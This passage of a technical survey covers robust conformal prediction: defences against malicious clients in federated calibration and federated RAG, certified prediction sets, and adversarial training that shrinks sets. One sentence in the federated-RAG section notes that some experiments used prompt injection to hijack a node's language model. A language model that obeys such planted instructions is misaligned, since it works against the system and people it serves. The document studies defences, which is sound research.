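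Noise spreads out the reported scores, which tends to raise the threshold. When 40% of clients added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, coverage rose to between 94% and 100%.

### How Rob-FCP excludes suspects

Rob-FCP, the defence that Kang and colleagues propose, relies on honest clients resembling one another. If K_b of the clients are honest, it works as follows:

1. Each client divides the range of scores into H bins and reports the share of its scores in each bin.
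2. The server computes the distance between every pair of these histograms.
3. It gives each client a maliciousness score, which is the average distance to its K_b − 1 nearest neighbours.
4. It keeps the K_b clients with the lowest maliciousness scores and computes the threshold from their histograms.

In an example with ten clients, seven are honest and three report only zeros. With five bins, the honest histograms are all close to (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and about 0.05 apart. The malicious clients' histograms are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), about 0.57 from the honest ones. An honest client has six honest neighbours, so its maliciousness score is about 0.05. A malicious client has only two other malicious clients near it, so four of its six nearest neighbours are honest and its score is 0.38. The method needs an honest majority because otherwise a malicious client's nearest neighbours could all be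 malicious.

The table shows results with 40% malicious clients and a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives coverage and average set size. "Ordinary" means federated calibration without a filter.

| Dataset | No attack | Low scores, ordinary | Low scores, Rob-FCP | Maximum scores, Rob-FCP | Noise, ordinary | Noise, Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2%, 1.83 | 80.5%, 1.28 | 89.9%, 1.78 | 90.2%, 1.80 | 94.1%, 2.23 | 92.3%, 2.18 |
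| CIFAR-10 | 89.8%, 2.31 | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 | 89.2%, 2.35 | 97.0%, 3.86 | 92.1%, 2.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.9%, 42.4 | 82.5%, 27.8 | 90.3%, 43.5 | 90.4%, 43.7 | 94.2%, 61.5 | 92.8%, 54.9 |
| SHHS | 89.7%, 1.35 | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 93.7%, 1.61 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
| PathMNIST | 90.1%, 1.36 | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 | 90.0%, 1.34 | 100%, 6.94 | 92.6%, 1.59 |

When the malicious clients reported maximum scores, ordinary calibration produced prediction sets containing every label on all five datasets. Rob-FCP removed almost all of the effect of both extreme attacks. It was less effective against noise, probably because a noisy histogram looks more like an honest one. On Tiny-ImageNet under the noise attack, coverage was between 89% and 91% for 10 to 1,000 bins, but 72% with two bins and 80% with 10,000. Two bins are too coarse to locate the threshold, and with 10,000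 the honest histograms become noisy.

### What the coverage bound depends on

The theorem behind Rob-FCP states that, with probability at least 1−β,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − P − N_m·σ / (n_b(1−τ)) − (ε·n_b + 1) / (n_b + K_b)

where

P = H·z / (2√n_b) · (1 + 2N_m / (n_b(1−τ)))

N_m is the number of examples the malicious clients hold in total, n_b is the number held by the smallest honest client, and τ is the ratio of malicious to honest clients. The factor z is a normal quantile that grows slowly with the number of bins and honest clients. An upper bound on coverage has similar penalties.

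The first penalty, P, allows for sampling error in the honest histograms. It shrinks as the honest clients get more data and grows with the number of bins. The second allows for real differences between honest clients, where σ is the largest ℓ1 distance between the histograms any two of them would have with unlimited data. The third is the sketch's error. As τ approaches 1, the first two penalties grow without limit.

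The guarantee is weak at realistic dataset sizes. With seven honest and three malicious clients of equal size, ten bins and β = 0.05, each client needs about 15 million examples before P falls to five percentage points. The second penalty is 5.25σ. If two honest clients differ only in which bin 1% of their examples fall into, σ is 0.02 and this penalty lowers the guarantee by more than ten percentage points. Kang and colleagues conclude that coverage approaches the target as the honest clients' datasets grow, but this holds only if the malicious clients' datasets do not grow with them. If all the clients stay equal in size, the second penalty does not shrink.

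The paper also reports that its bounds are close to the measured coverage on Tiny-ImageNet. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, since the dataset has only 20,000 images outside its training set. An appendix derives another version of the theorem from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which may explain the difference.

### Honest clients that look malicious

The second penalty reflects a weakness, because an honest client with unusual patients can be as far from the other clients as a dishonest one. Suppose four honest hospitals have difficult cases, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and three have easier cases, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. Three malicious clients copy the histograms of the hospitals with easier cases. Six clients then look alike, and the four hospitals with difficult cases are the outliers. Rob-FCP excludes three of those four, the threshold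 falls to 0.74, and coverage over the honest hospitals is 82%, compared with 87% without any filter.

Kang and colleagues tested mimicry, but their malicious clients copied a randomly chosen honest client, not the one whose scores would do the most damage. On Tiny-ImageNet, coverage under this attack stayed between 88% and 92% with or without Rob-FCP. They argue that a well-trained model's score distributions vary less between clients than gradients do during training, which makes malicious scores harder to disguise. Their other results support this for the client differences they created. Under the low-score attack with 40% malicious clients, Rob-FCP kept coverage between 89% and 91% on the four image datasets, even when the clients had very different mixes of classes. Each federation of real hospitals would have to test whether its members are that similar.

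### When nobody knows how many clients are malicious

Rob-FCP needs an accurate value of K_b. In a test on Tiny-ImageNet with 25% malicious clients, coverage was 90.8% when the assumed share of malicious clients was correct. It fell to 86.8% when the assumed share was 5%, because malicious clients remained in the calibration, and to 88.0% when it was 45%, because honest clients were excluded.

Kang and colleagues therefore estimate the number by treating the honest histograms as draws from one multivariate normal distribution. The server starts by assuming that half of the clients are honest and ranks all of them by maliciousness score. For each possible number z, it fits the distribution to the z least suspicious clients and computes

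(average log-likelihood of those z clients) − (average log-likelihood of the others)

The method chooses the z with the largest difference as its estimate of the number of malicious clients, and can then repeat the procedure with that number. A second theorem shows that the estimate is probably exact if every malicious histogram lies far from the honest average compared with the spread of the honest ones. The theorem offers little protection against malicious histograms that are close to the honest ones, and a single normal distribution doesn't describe a federation with two types of hospital. When 10% of clients were malicious and their number was unknown, coverage was between 89% and 92% for all five datasets and all three attacks.

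### Partial sharing against poisoned training

Rob-FCP treats the trained model as fixed, but malicious clients usually take part in training too. A poisoned model makes larger errors, so the intervals widen even if calibration is sound. It can also make the honest clients' scores differ more, which makes malicious clients harder to filter out.

*Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) adds protection during training. In each round, a client exchanges only a random M of the model's D parameters with the server. If a malicious client adds noise to all 50 parameters of a model and only 15 reach the server, the expected squared length of the noise is 30% of what it would be if all 50 were shared, and communication falls by 70%. After training, the server filters the clients' histograms much as Rob-FCP does.

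The longer paper, *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), proves the M/D reduction for random noise that doesn't depend on which parameters the client will send. Its analysis of the model's error covers only linear regression. The reduction is relative, so an attacker who can send stronger noise can cancel it. Partial updates also slow learning, so the theory doesn't guarantee a better model. Another theorem gives conditions under which the filter removes exactly the malicious clients, but it assumes that all honest clients would have the same distribution of errors under the ideal model.

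In simulations with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, partial sharing and Rob-FCP both had 90% coverage, but partial sharing gave narrower intervals (1.76 wide, compared with 2.04). Without a filter, low reports cut coverage to 87.5%, exactly as the formula predicts, and high reports widened the intervals to 7.77. (The paper calls low reports an "efficiency attack" and high ones a "coverage attack", the reverse of the names in the Rob-FCP paper.) On real data about the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, sending a quarter of the parameters gave intervals 64 kelvins wide, compared with 74 for Rob-FCP. The conference paper had reported a much larger advantage in a very similar simulation, with intervals 1.8 times tighter than Rob-FCP's.

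Rob-FCP has no defence during training, so it is a weak point of comparison. Lari and colleagues also tested established ways of combining updates, such as taking the median of each parameter across clients. These are average interval widths, all with the calibration filter:

| Training method | Parameters sent | Random noise | ALIE | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (Rob-FCP) | 100% | 2.04 | 0.43 | training diverged |
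| Partial sharing | 20% | 1.62 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Median | 100% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Median with partial sharing | 20% | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |

ALIE ("a little is enough") keeps malicious updates within the normal variation of honest ones, and sign-flipping sends updates in the wrong direction. The set-up differs between the attacks, so the widths are comparable only within a column. Against random noise, the median gives intervals about a quarter as wide as partial sharing does. Adding partial sharing to the median widens the intervals slightly but cuts traffic by 80%, so the main benefit of partial sharing is that it reduces communication. A test with a neural network of about 211,000 parameters, which predicted the year of a song's release, supports this. Sending 30% of the parameters gave intervals of 27.6 years, compared with 28.9 for full sharing, but the widths varied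 by about four years between the five runs.

The longer paper also gives a simpler rule for when the number of malicious clients is unknown. The rule excludes any client whose histogram is much farther from the median histogram than is typical. In the simulations, it excluded all 20 malicious clients and about one honest client.

### Nodes that can also lie about new questions

In the methods described so far, malicious clients influence the threshold but don't score the new example. Clients do score it in federated retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions using documents that stay with their owners. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) describes a version for honest participants. Each node searches its own documents and scores a fixed list of candidate answers. A central hub averages the scores and returns every candidate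 at or below a calibrated threshold. Compressing each score to eight bits changed coverage by at most 0.3 percentage points.

A malicious node in this system can report low scores during calibration, which lowers the threshold, and high scores for the new question, which pushes the right answer out of the prediction set. When two of 16 nodes did both with GPT-2 as the scorer, coverage on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, fell to 55%.

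In *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction*, Dubey, Guha and Huo (2026) have all K nodes score the same calibration questions, and the operator declares a limit A on the number of malicious nodes. Any group of at least K − A nodes could be the honest one, so the hub considers every such group instead of trying to identify the malicious nodes. For each group, it averages the members' scores and computes a threshold from the group's own calibration averages. It keeps a candidate if at least one group's average score for it is no higher than that group's threshold.

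The truly honest nodes form one of these groups, so the set contains every answer they would have included alone. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α, whatever the other nodes report. Malicious nodes can add answers, but they can't cause a miss on a question the honest nodes would have covered. This is stronger than a guarantee on average coverage, under which an attacker may be able to choose where the misses fall. The paper also proves that, if the hub has only the nodes' reports, any rule that produces smaller sets might drop an answer the honest nodes would have kept.

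Requiring the same group at both stages makes the sets smaller. In the paper's example, 16 nodes answer which dry material conducts electricity, and two of them are malicious. The malicious nodes report scores of 0.8 on every calibration question and 0.9 for every answer option. The honest nodes report 0 on the calibration questions, 0 for copper and 0.1 for wood. A simpler rule compares the lowest average for wood in any group with the highest threshold in any group. It keeps wood because the lowest average is 0.1, from the honest nodes, and the highest threshold is 0.114, from a group with both malicious nodes. But the honest group's threshold is 0, and a group with both malicious nodes has an average of 0.214 for wood. Wood's average is above the threshold in every group, so the method returns only copper.

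Dubey and colleagues tested this with 16 nodes, two of them malicious, and a 90% coverage target. The set sizes below are for malicious nodes that always report the maximum. The last column shows the effect of the low-then-high attack on a plain average.

| Scorer and questions | Honest nodes only | Same group at both stages | Simpler rule | Coverage of plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenBookQA | 3.53 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 54.6% |
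| Llama-3.2-3B, OpenBookQA | 1.72 | 1.87 | 2.10 | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenBookQA | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MedQA-US | 2.18 | 2.31 | 2.63 | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Med | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.75 | 85.1% |

All these questions have four options, so the GPT-2 sets carry very little information. With the strongest scorer, the robust sets were at most about 0.13 answers larger than those of the honest nodes alone, and coverage stayed at about 90% or higher under both attacks. Some of the Llama experiments used prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a node's language model, and the method reached the target in those experiments too. A shortcut similar to Rob-FCP, which dropped the two nodes that had erred most on earlier questions, gave smaller sets but lost answers that the honest nodes supported in two thirds of the runs.

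The method needs labelled questions that the hub can show to every node, whereas hospitals in ordinary federated calibration keep their calibration records private. It also assumes that attackers can't create extra identities and that the same nodes are malicious throughout. The simpler rule remains valid if the malicious nodes change from one question to the next. If nodes fail at random, the guarantee drops by at most the probability that more than A fail. When each of 16 nodes fails with a probability between 1% and 10%, setting A between two and five, depending on that probability, keeps the risk below 1%. The hub checked only 137 groups in these tests, but it would have to check 43,745 with 64 nodes and A set to three.

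Malicious nodes can still inflate the prediction sets by reversing the attack, reporting high scores during calibration and low scores for the new question. If the coverage target is well above the scorer's accuracy, every version of the method then returns nearly every possible answer.

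## What robustness costs in set size, and what training can recover

Certifying prediction sets against altered test inputs makes them larger, but the published sizes come from different networks and radii. The table lists results for the ℓ2 norm and a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Dataset | Radius | Network | Average set size | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ with PTT | CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | ResNet-110, noisy training | 1.87 | 2,048 |
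| CAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | ResNet-110, noisy training | 2.18 | 2,000 |
| BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | ResNet-110, noisy training | 1.95 | 2,000 |
| RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | ResNet | 2.9 | 1 |
| VRCP-I | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Small convolutional network | 4.45 | 1 verifier run |
| RSCP+ with PTT | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | Small convolutional network | 8.4 | 1,024 |
| Lip-rcp | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1-Lipschitz network | 1.89 | 1 |
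| CAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1-Lipschitz network | 2.30 | 1,024 |
| RSCP+ with PTT | ImageNet | 0.25 | ResNet-50, noisy training | 10.3 | 1,024 |
| RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.25 | ResNet | 34 | 1 |
| Lip-rcp | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1-Lipschitz network | 111 | 1 |

Set sizes are comparable only between rows that share a dataset, a network and a radius. The first three rows nearly meet this condition, because the tests used ResNet-110 networks from the same source and the same noise level. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that BinCP outperforms RSCP+, but once RSCP+ includes PTT, its sets are about as small as BinCP's. Yan and colleagues calibrated on 4,750 images, while the BinCP tests usually used 100 to 250, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

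Two pairs of rows each compare a deterministic method with a smoothing method on the same network. The deterministic method gave smaller sets in both pairs, but neither network had been trained for smoothing, so neither was a natural choice for it.

Researchers who work on smoothing report the opposite. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that BinCP's sets were half the size of VRCP's at a radius of 0.02. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same general claim for smoothing and add that verifiers are limited to simpler models and small radii. BinCP used deep ResNets trained on noisy images, while VRCP used much smaller networks, which probably explains much of the difference in set size. A fairer test would give each method a network that suits it and match the networks' accuracy on clean images.

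Certificates for single labels show a similar pattern. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that smoothing certified the correct label for 56.1% of ImageNet images, while a deterministic method on a different architecture certified 35.0% using one model run per image.

Comparing robust sets with ordinary sets from the same network understates how much robustness enlarges the sets, because a network chosen for robustness often produces larger ordinary sets too. On CIFAR-10, a standard, unprotected ResNet-50 produces sets of 1.09 labels on average. With smoothing, the noise-trained network averages about 1.5 labels before any allowance for an attack, and RSCP+ with PTT raises this to 1.87. Roughly half of the increase therefore comes from the noise and the network, and half from the certificate.

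### What an average hides

Suppose two systems classify images into 200 categories. One returns a single label for half of the images and all 200 for the rest, an average of 100.5. The other returns 100 labels every time. Their average set sizes are almost equal, but the first system gives a usable answer half the time and shows which images need a person's attention, while the second never narrows the choice enough to help.

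The first system's trivial sets always contain the true label, so it can reach 90% coverage even if 20% of its single-label answers are wrong. Someone who acts only on the single-label answers would then be wrong twice as often as the 90% coverage suggests.

Averages from real experiments also combine sets of very different sizes. RCP1's ImageNet sets averaged 34 labels at a radius of 0.25, but 43% of them had at most ten, so the rest must have averaged at least 52.

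An average over repeated experiments can also hide repetitions in which every set is trivial, as with PTT on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, Yan and colleagues reported an average of 26.1 labels with PTT and the HPS score, with a standard deviation of 15.5. If two of the 50 repetitions were trivial, they would account for nearly all of this spread, and the other 48 would average about 23 labels. A user with an unlucky calibration set would get no information about any image until someone recalibrated the system.

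Average set size can also fall because coverage is lower or more sets are empty. Papers would be easier to compare if they reported the shares of single-label, empty and trivial sets alongside the average, and coverage for each.

### Adversarial training

A defender can also try to reduce set sizes by changing how the network learns. Adversarial training is the standard method for making networks harder to attack. At each step, the training program attacks a batch of images, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. The goal is to minimize

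average over training examples of ( highest loss at any x̃ in B(x) )

PGD only approximates the highest loss, so the trained network has no certificate. Coverage still depends on calibration, and the training affects only how large the sets must be.

*The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* shows how much adversarial training can reduce set size under attack. The experiments used the APS score, a 90% coverage target and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and attacked the calibration and test images in the same way. For networks without adversarial training, 100-step PGD pushed the average set size close to the number of classes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-50 trained on ten-step PGD attacks, the average set contained 3.1 of the 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 23.8 of the 100 on CIFAR-100.

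This protection makes prediction sets larger on clean images. The adversarially trained network's sets averaged 1.62 labels on CIFAR-10 and 6.19 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.03 and 2.39 for networks with ordinary training.

### Why higher accuracy can mean larger sets

Two popular variants of adversarial training aim for higher accuracy under attack. TRADES penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. The table, from the same paper, compares their average set sizes with those from standard adversarial training:

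| Dataset (classes) | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack | MART, AutoAttack | Standard, PGD | TRADES, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 2.54 | 2.49 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 14.3 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Caltech-256 (257) | 23.7 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| CUB-200 (200) | 17.8 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 52.2 |

MART gave larger sets on all four datasets. TRADES gave larger sets than standard training on every dataset under PGD, but smaller sets on three of the four under AutoAttack.

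The paper explains the larger sets by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is

H = −(sum over all labels k of π_k(x) · log π_k(x))

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label has an equal share. TRADES and MART produced distributions with higher entropy than standard training did. APS adds up probabilities starting with the most probable label, so it tends to admit more labels when the probability is spread more evenly. TRADES probably raises entropy because it penalizes a confident prediction on the clean image if the network can't repeat it on the attacked one.

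Accuracy doesn't capture this effect because it measures only how often the true label ranks first. Under PGD on CIFAR-100, TRADES raised accuracy from 28.5% to 32.1% but also enlarged the sets. For the roughly 68% of images it still misclassified, set size depends partly on whether the true label ranks third or thirtieth.

### Training for lower uncertainty

The paper proposes uncertainty-reducing adversarial training (AT-UR), which changes the loss in two ways. A defender can use either change alone or both together.

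One change adds 0.3 times the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities to the loss on each attacked image, which rewards the network for concentrating probability on fewer labels.

The other assigns each image a weight based on the rank of its true label. The weight is one plus the density of a beta distribution that peaks just below the top rank. With 100 classes and one of the recommended settings, the weight is 1 if the true label ranks first, about 4.9 if it ranks third, and about 1.4 if it ranks 51st. Training therefore concentrates on images where the network is nearly right. Focusing on the hardest images instead increased the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 23.8 labels to 27.2.

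These are the average set sizes when each change is added to standard adversarial training:

| Dataset | Entropy term, AutoAttack | Rank weighting, AutoAttack | Entropy term, PGD | Rank weighting, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 21.2 | 18.5 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| CUB-200 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 |

Rank weighting reduced set size on Caltech-256 by 22% under AutoAttack and 18% under PGD, but the reduction on CIFAR-10 was negligible. Coverage on Caltech-256 also fell slightly under AutoAttack, from 94.4% to 93.5%, which explains part of the reduction there. The paper also varied the threshold and plotted set size against coverage. On three datasets, rank weighting still gave smaller sets over a wide range of coverage levels.

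The smaller sets often come with lower accuracy. Adding the entropy term to TRADES on Caltech-256 gave the largest reduction under AutoAttack, from an average of 22.8 labels to 15.0, but accuracy on clean images fell from 69.6% to 57.2%. The gains also depend on the strength of the attack. Under PGD attacks on Caltech-256, rank weighting alone gave slightly larger sets than standard training at strengths of 12/255 and 16/255, although the paper describes its method as consistently better at all four strengths tested.

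The paper claims to prove that the rank-weighted loss bounds the expected set size from above, but the proof drops a constant, K(1−α), where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes and a 90% target, this constant is 90 labels, far more than any average set size measured on CIFAR-100 after adversarial training. The evidence for rank weighting therefore comes from the experiments rather than from the theorem.

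AT-UR also doesn't certify coverage. The paper acknowledges that its tests assume a known attack, so that the defender can calibrate on the same one. Under an attack that maximizes entropy instead of causing errors, the entropy term reduced the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 23.8 labels to 21.8.

### A theorem that adversarial training shrinks sets

Qian and Xing appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They state in their third theorem that adversarial training gives smaller prediction sets when the sets are built with the HPS score.

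Let p be the probability that the network gives the true label of an attacked image, and q the threshold. A wrong label enters the set if its probability is at least 1−q. Qian and Xing assume that the remaining probability, 1−p, is divided at random among the K−1 wrong labels, with every division equally likely. The expected number of wrong labels in the set is then

(K−1) · ( 1 − (1−q)/(1−p) )^(K−2)

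if p is below q, and zero otherwise.

Suppose there are ten classes and a network trained on clean data has p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The formula gives 1.5 wrong labels per set. If adversarial training raises p to 0.6 and lowers q to 0.85, the formula gives only 0.2. A higher p leaves less probability for the wrong labels, and a lower q means each needs more probability to enter the set.

The printed theorem contains two mistakes that cancel out. It states that adversarial training lowers the ratio (1−q)/(1−p), and that a lower ratio gives smaller sets. Both statements are backwards, but the conclusion that adversarial training gives smaller sets follows from the argument in the proof.

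The theorem also assumes that adversarial training raises the true label's probability under attack, which is much of what a defender would want to know. The cited support is a result for two-layer networks. The theorem uses a single value of p for all images, although p varies greatly between them. It assumes that the remaining probability is divided at random among the other labels, but a real network is likely to give "dog" more probability than "lorry" for a photograph of a cat.

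Adversarial training shrank the prediction sets in the experiments. With calibration and test attacks both at 16/255, a vision transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images produced sets averaging 8.6 labels. Sets from transformers trained on attacks of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 averaged 5.3, 3.2 and 1.03 labels, all with coverage close to 90%.

The smallest of these averages is probably a poor guide to set sizes under stronger attacks, because both training and testing used single-step FGSM attacks. A network can learn to resist these without resisting stronger ones. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the FGSM-trained network needed far larger sets under 40-step PGD than on clean images.

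### Whether the two results conflict

The main results of the two papers don't conflict, because they use different baselines. Qian and Xing compare adversarial training with clean training, while *The Pitfalls and Promise* compares TRADES and MART with standard adversarial training. Its results also show that networks without any adversarial training need far larger sets under attack.

Qian and Xing's argument suggests that a network with higher accuracy under attack should have smaller sets. TRADES is a counterexample, at least with APS. Under PGD it was more accurate than standard adversarial training on three of the four datasets, but its sets were larger on all four. The theorem can't cover such a case because it assumes a fixed split of probability among the wrong labels. TRADES might do better with HPS, which compares each label's probability with a cut-off instead of adding up the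 probabilities of higher-ranked labels.

The papers also differ on how entropy affects set size. In their conclusion, Qian and Xing attribute the smaller sets to "increased output entropy", whereas AT-UR gets smaller sets by reducing entropy. Qian and Xing's own theorem is more consistent with reduced entropy, since giving more probability to the true label usually lowers entropy.

### Simulating the certificate during training

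With Gaussian smoothing, the allowance for an attack depends only on the radius and the noise, so it is the same for a fragile network and a robust one. Training a network to resist attacks therefore shrinks its certified sets only if the training also separates the scores of right and wrong labels more clearly on noisy images.

Yan and colleagues designed robust conformal training (RCT) for this purpose. It builds on conformal training, an earlier method that simulates calibration and prediction within each training batch. Their version also simulates the smoothing and the raised threshold:

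1. Divide the batch into a calibration part and a prediction part.
2. Compute each smoothed score from eight noisy copies of the image.
3. Find the threshold from the calibration part and add r/σ.
4. Give each label of each image in the prediction part a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which is high when the label scores well below the raised threshold.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

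As with the soft set size in OPSA, the gradual membership provides a useful gradient. A smooth version of sorting does the same for the threshold. With c(k) for the membership of label k, the loss for an image with true label y is

1 − c(y) + λ · max( 0, (sum over all labels k of c(k)) − 1 )

The first part penalizes leaving out the true label, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes a soft set size above one.

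Yan and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer. They then calibrated with RSCP+ and PTT as usual, so the coverage guarantee is certified for the ℓ2 ball and doesn't depend on whether the training succeeded. These are the average set sizes with 256 noisy copies and a radius of 0.125:

| Dataset and score | PTT | PTT with RCT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HPS | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 2.69 | 2.82 |
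| CIFAR-100, HPS | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The reduction from 26.1 to 18.3 labels overstates the usual benefit, because the first average probably includes two data splits that produced trivial sets. On the other splits, the average would fall from about 23 labels to 18. RCT also lowered the standard deviation from 15.5 to 1.1, so its main benefit in this test may have been preventing trivial sets. It didn't help on CIFAR-10, and Yan and colleagues didn't use it on ImageNet.

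Conformal training works better when it simulates the smoothing. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 without PTT or the correction for sampling error, conformal training that ignored smoothing enlarged the HPS sets from 2.11 labels to 3.50, while RCT, which simulates it, reduced them to 1.93.

### Training against the set-inflating attack

OPSA-AT, from Bao and colleagues, combines adversarial training with conformal training. Standard adversarial training perturbs each image to raise the loss on its true label. OPSA-AT instead perturbs images with OPSA, their attack that enlarges prediction sets, and trains the network to keep the sets small on those images. AT-UR, by contrast, trains against an attack designed to cause errors.

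Bao and colleagues report that this training improves robustness against OPSA and other attacks. As with AT-UR, the improvement is empirical rather than certified, and coverage is guaranteed only against the attack used in calibration. OPSA is an approximate search, so a stronger attack on set size could produce larger sets than those that arose during training.
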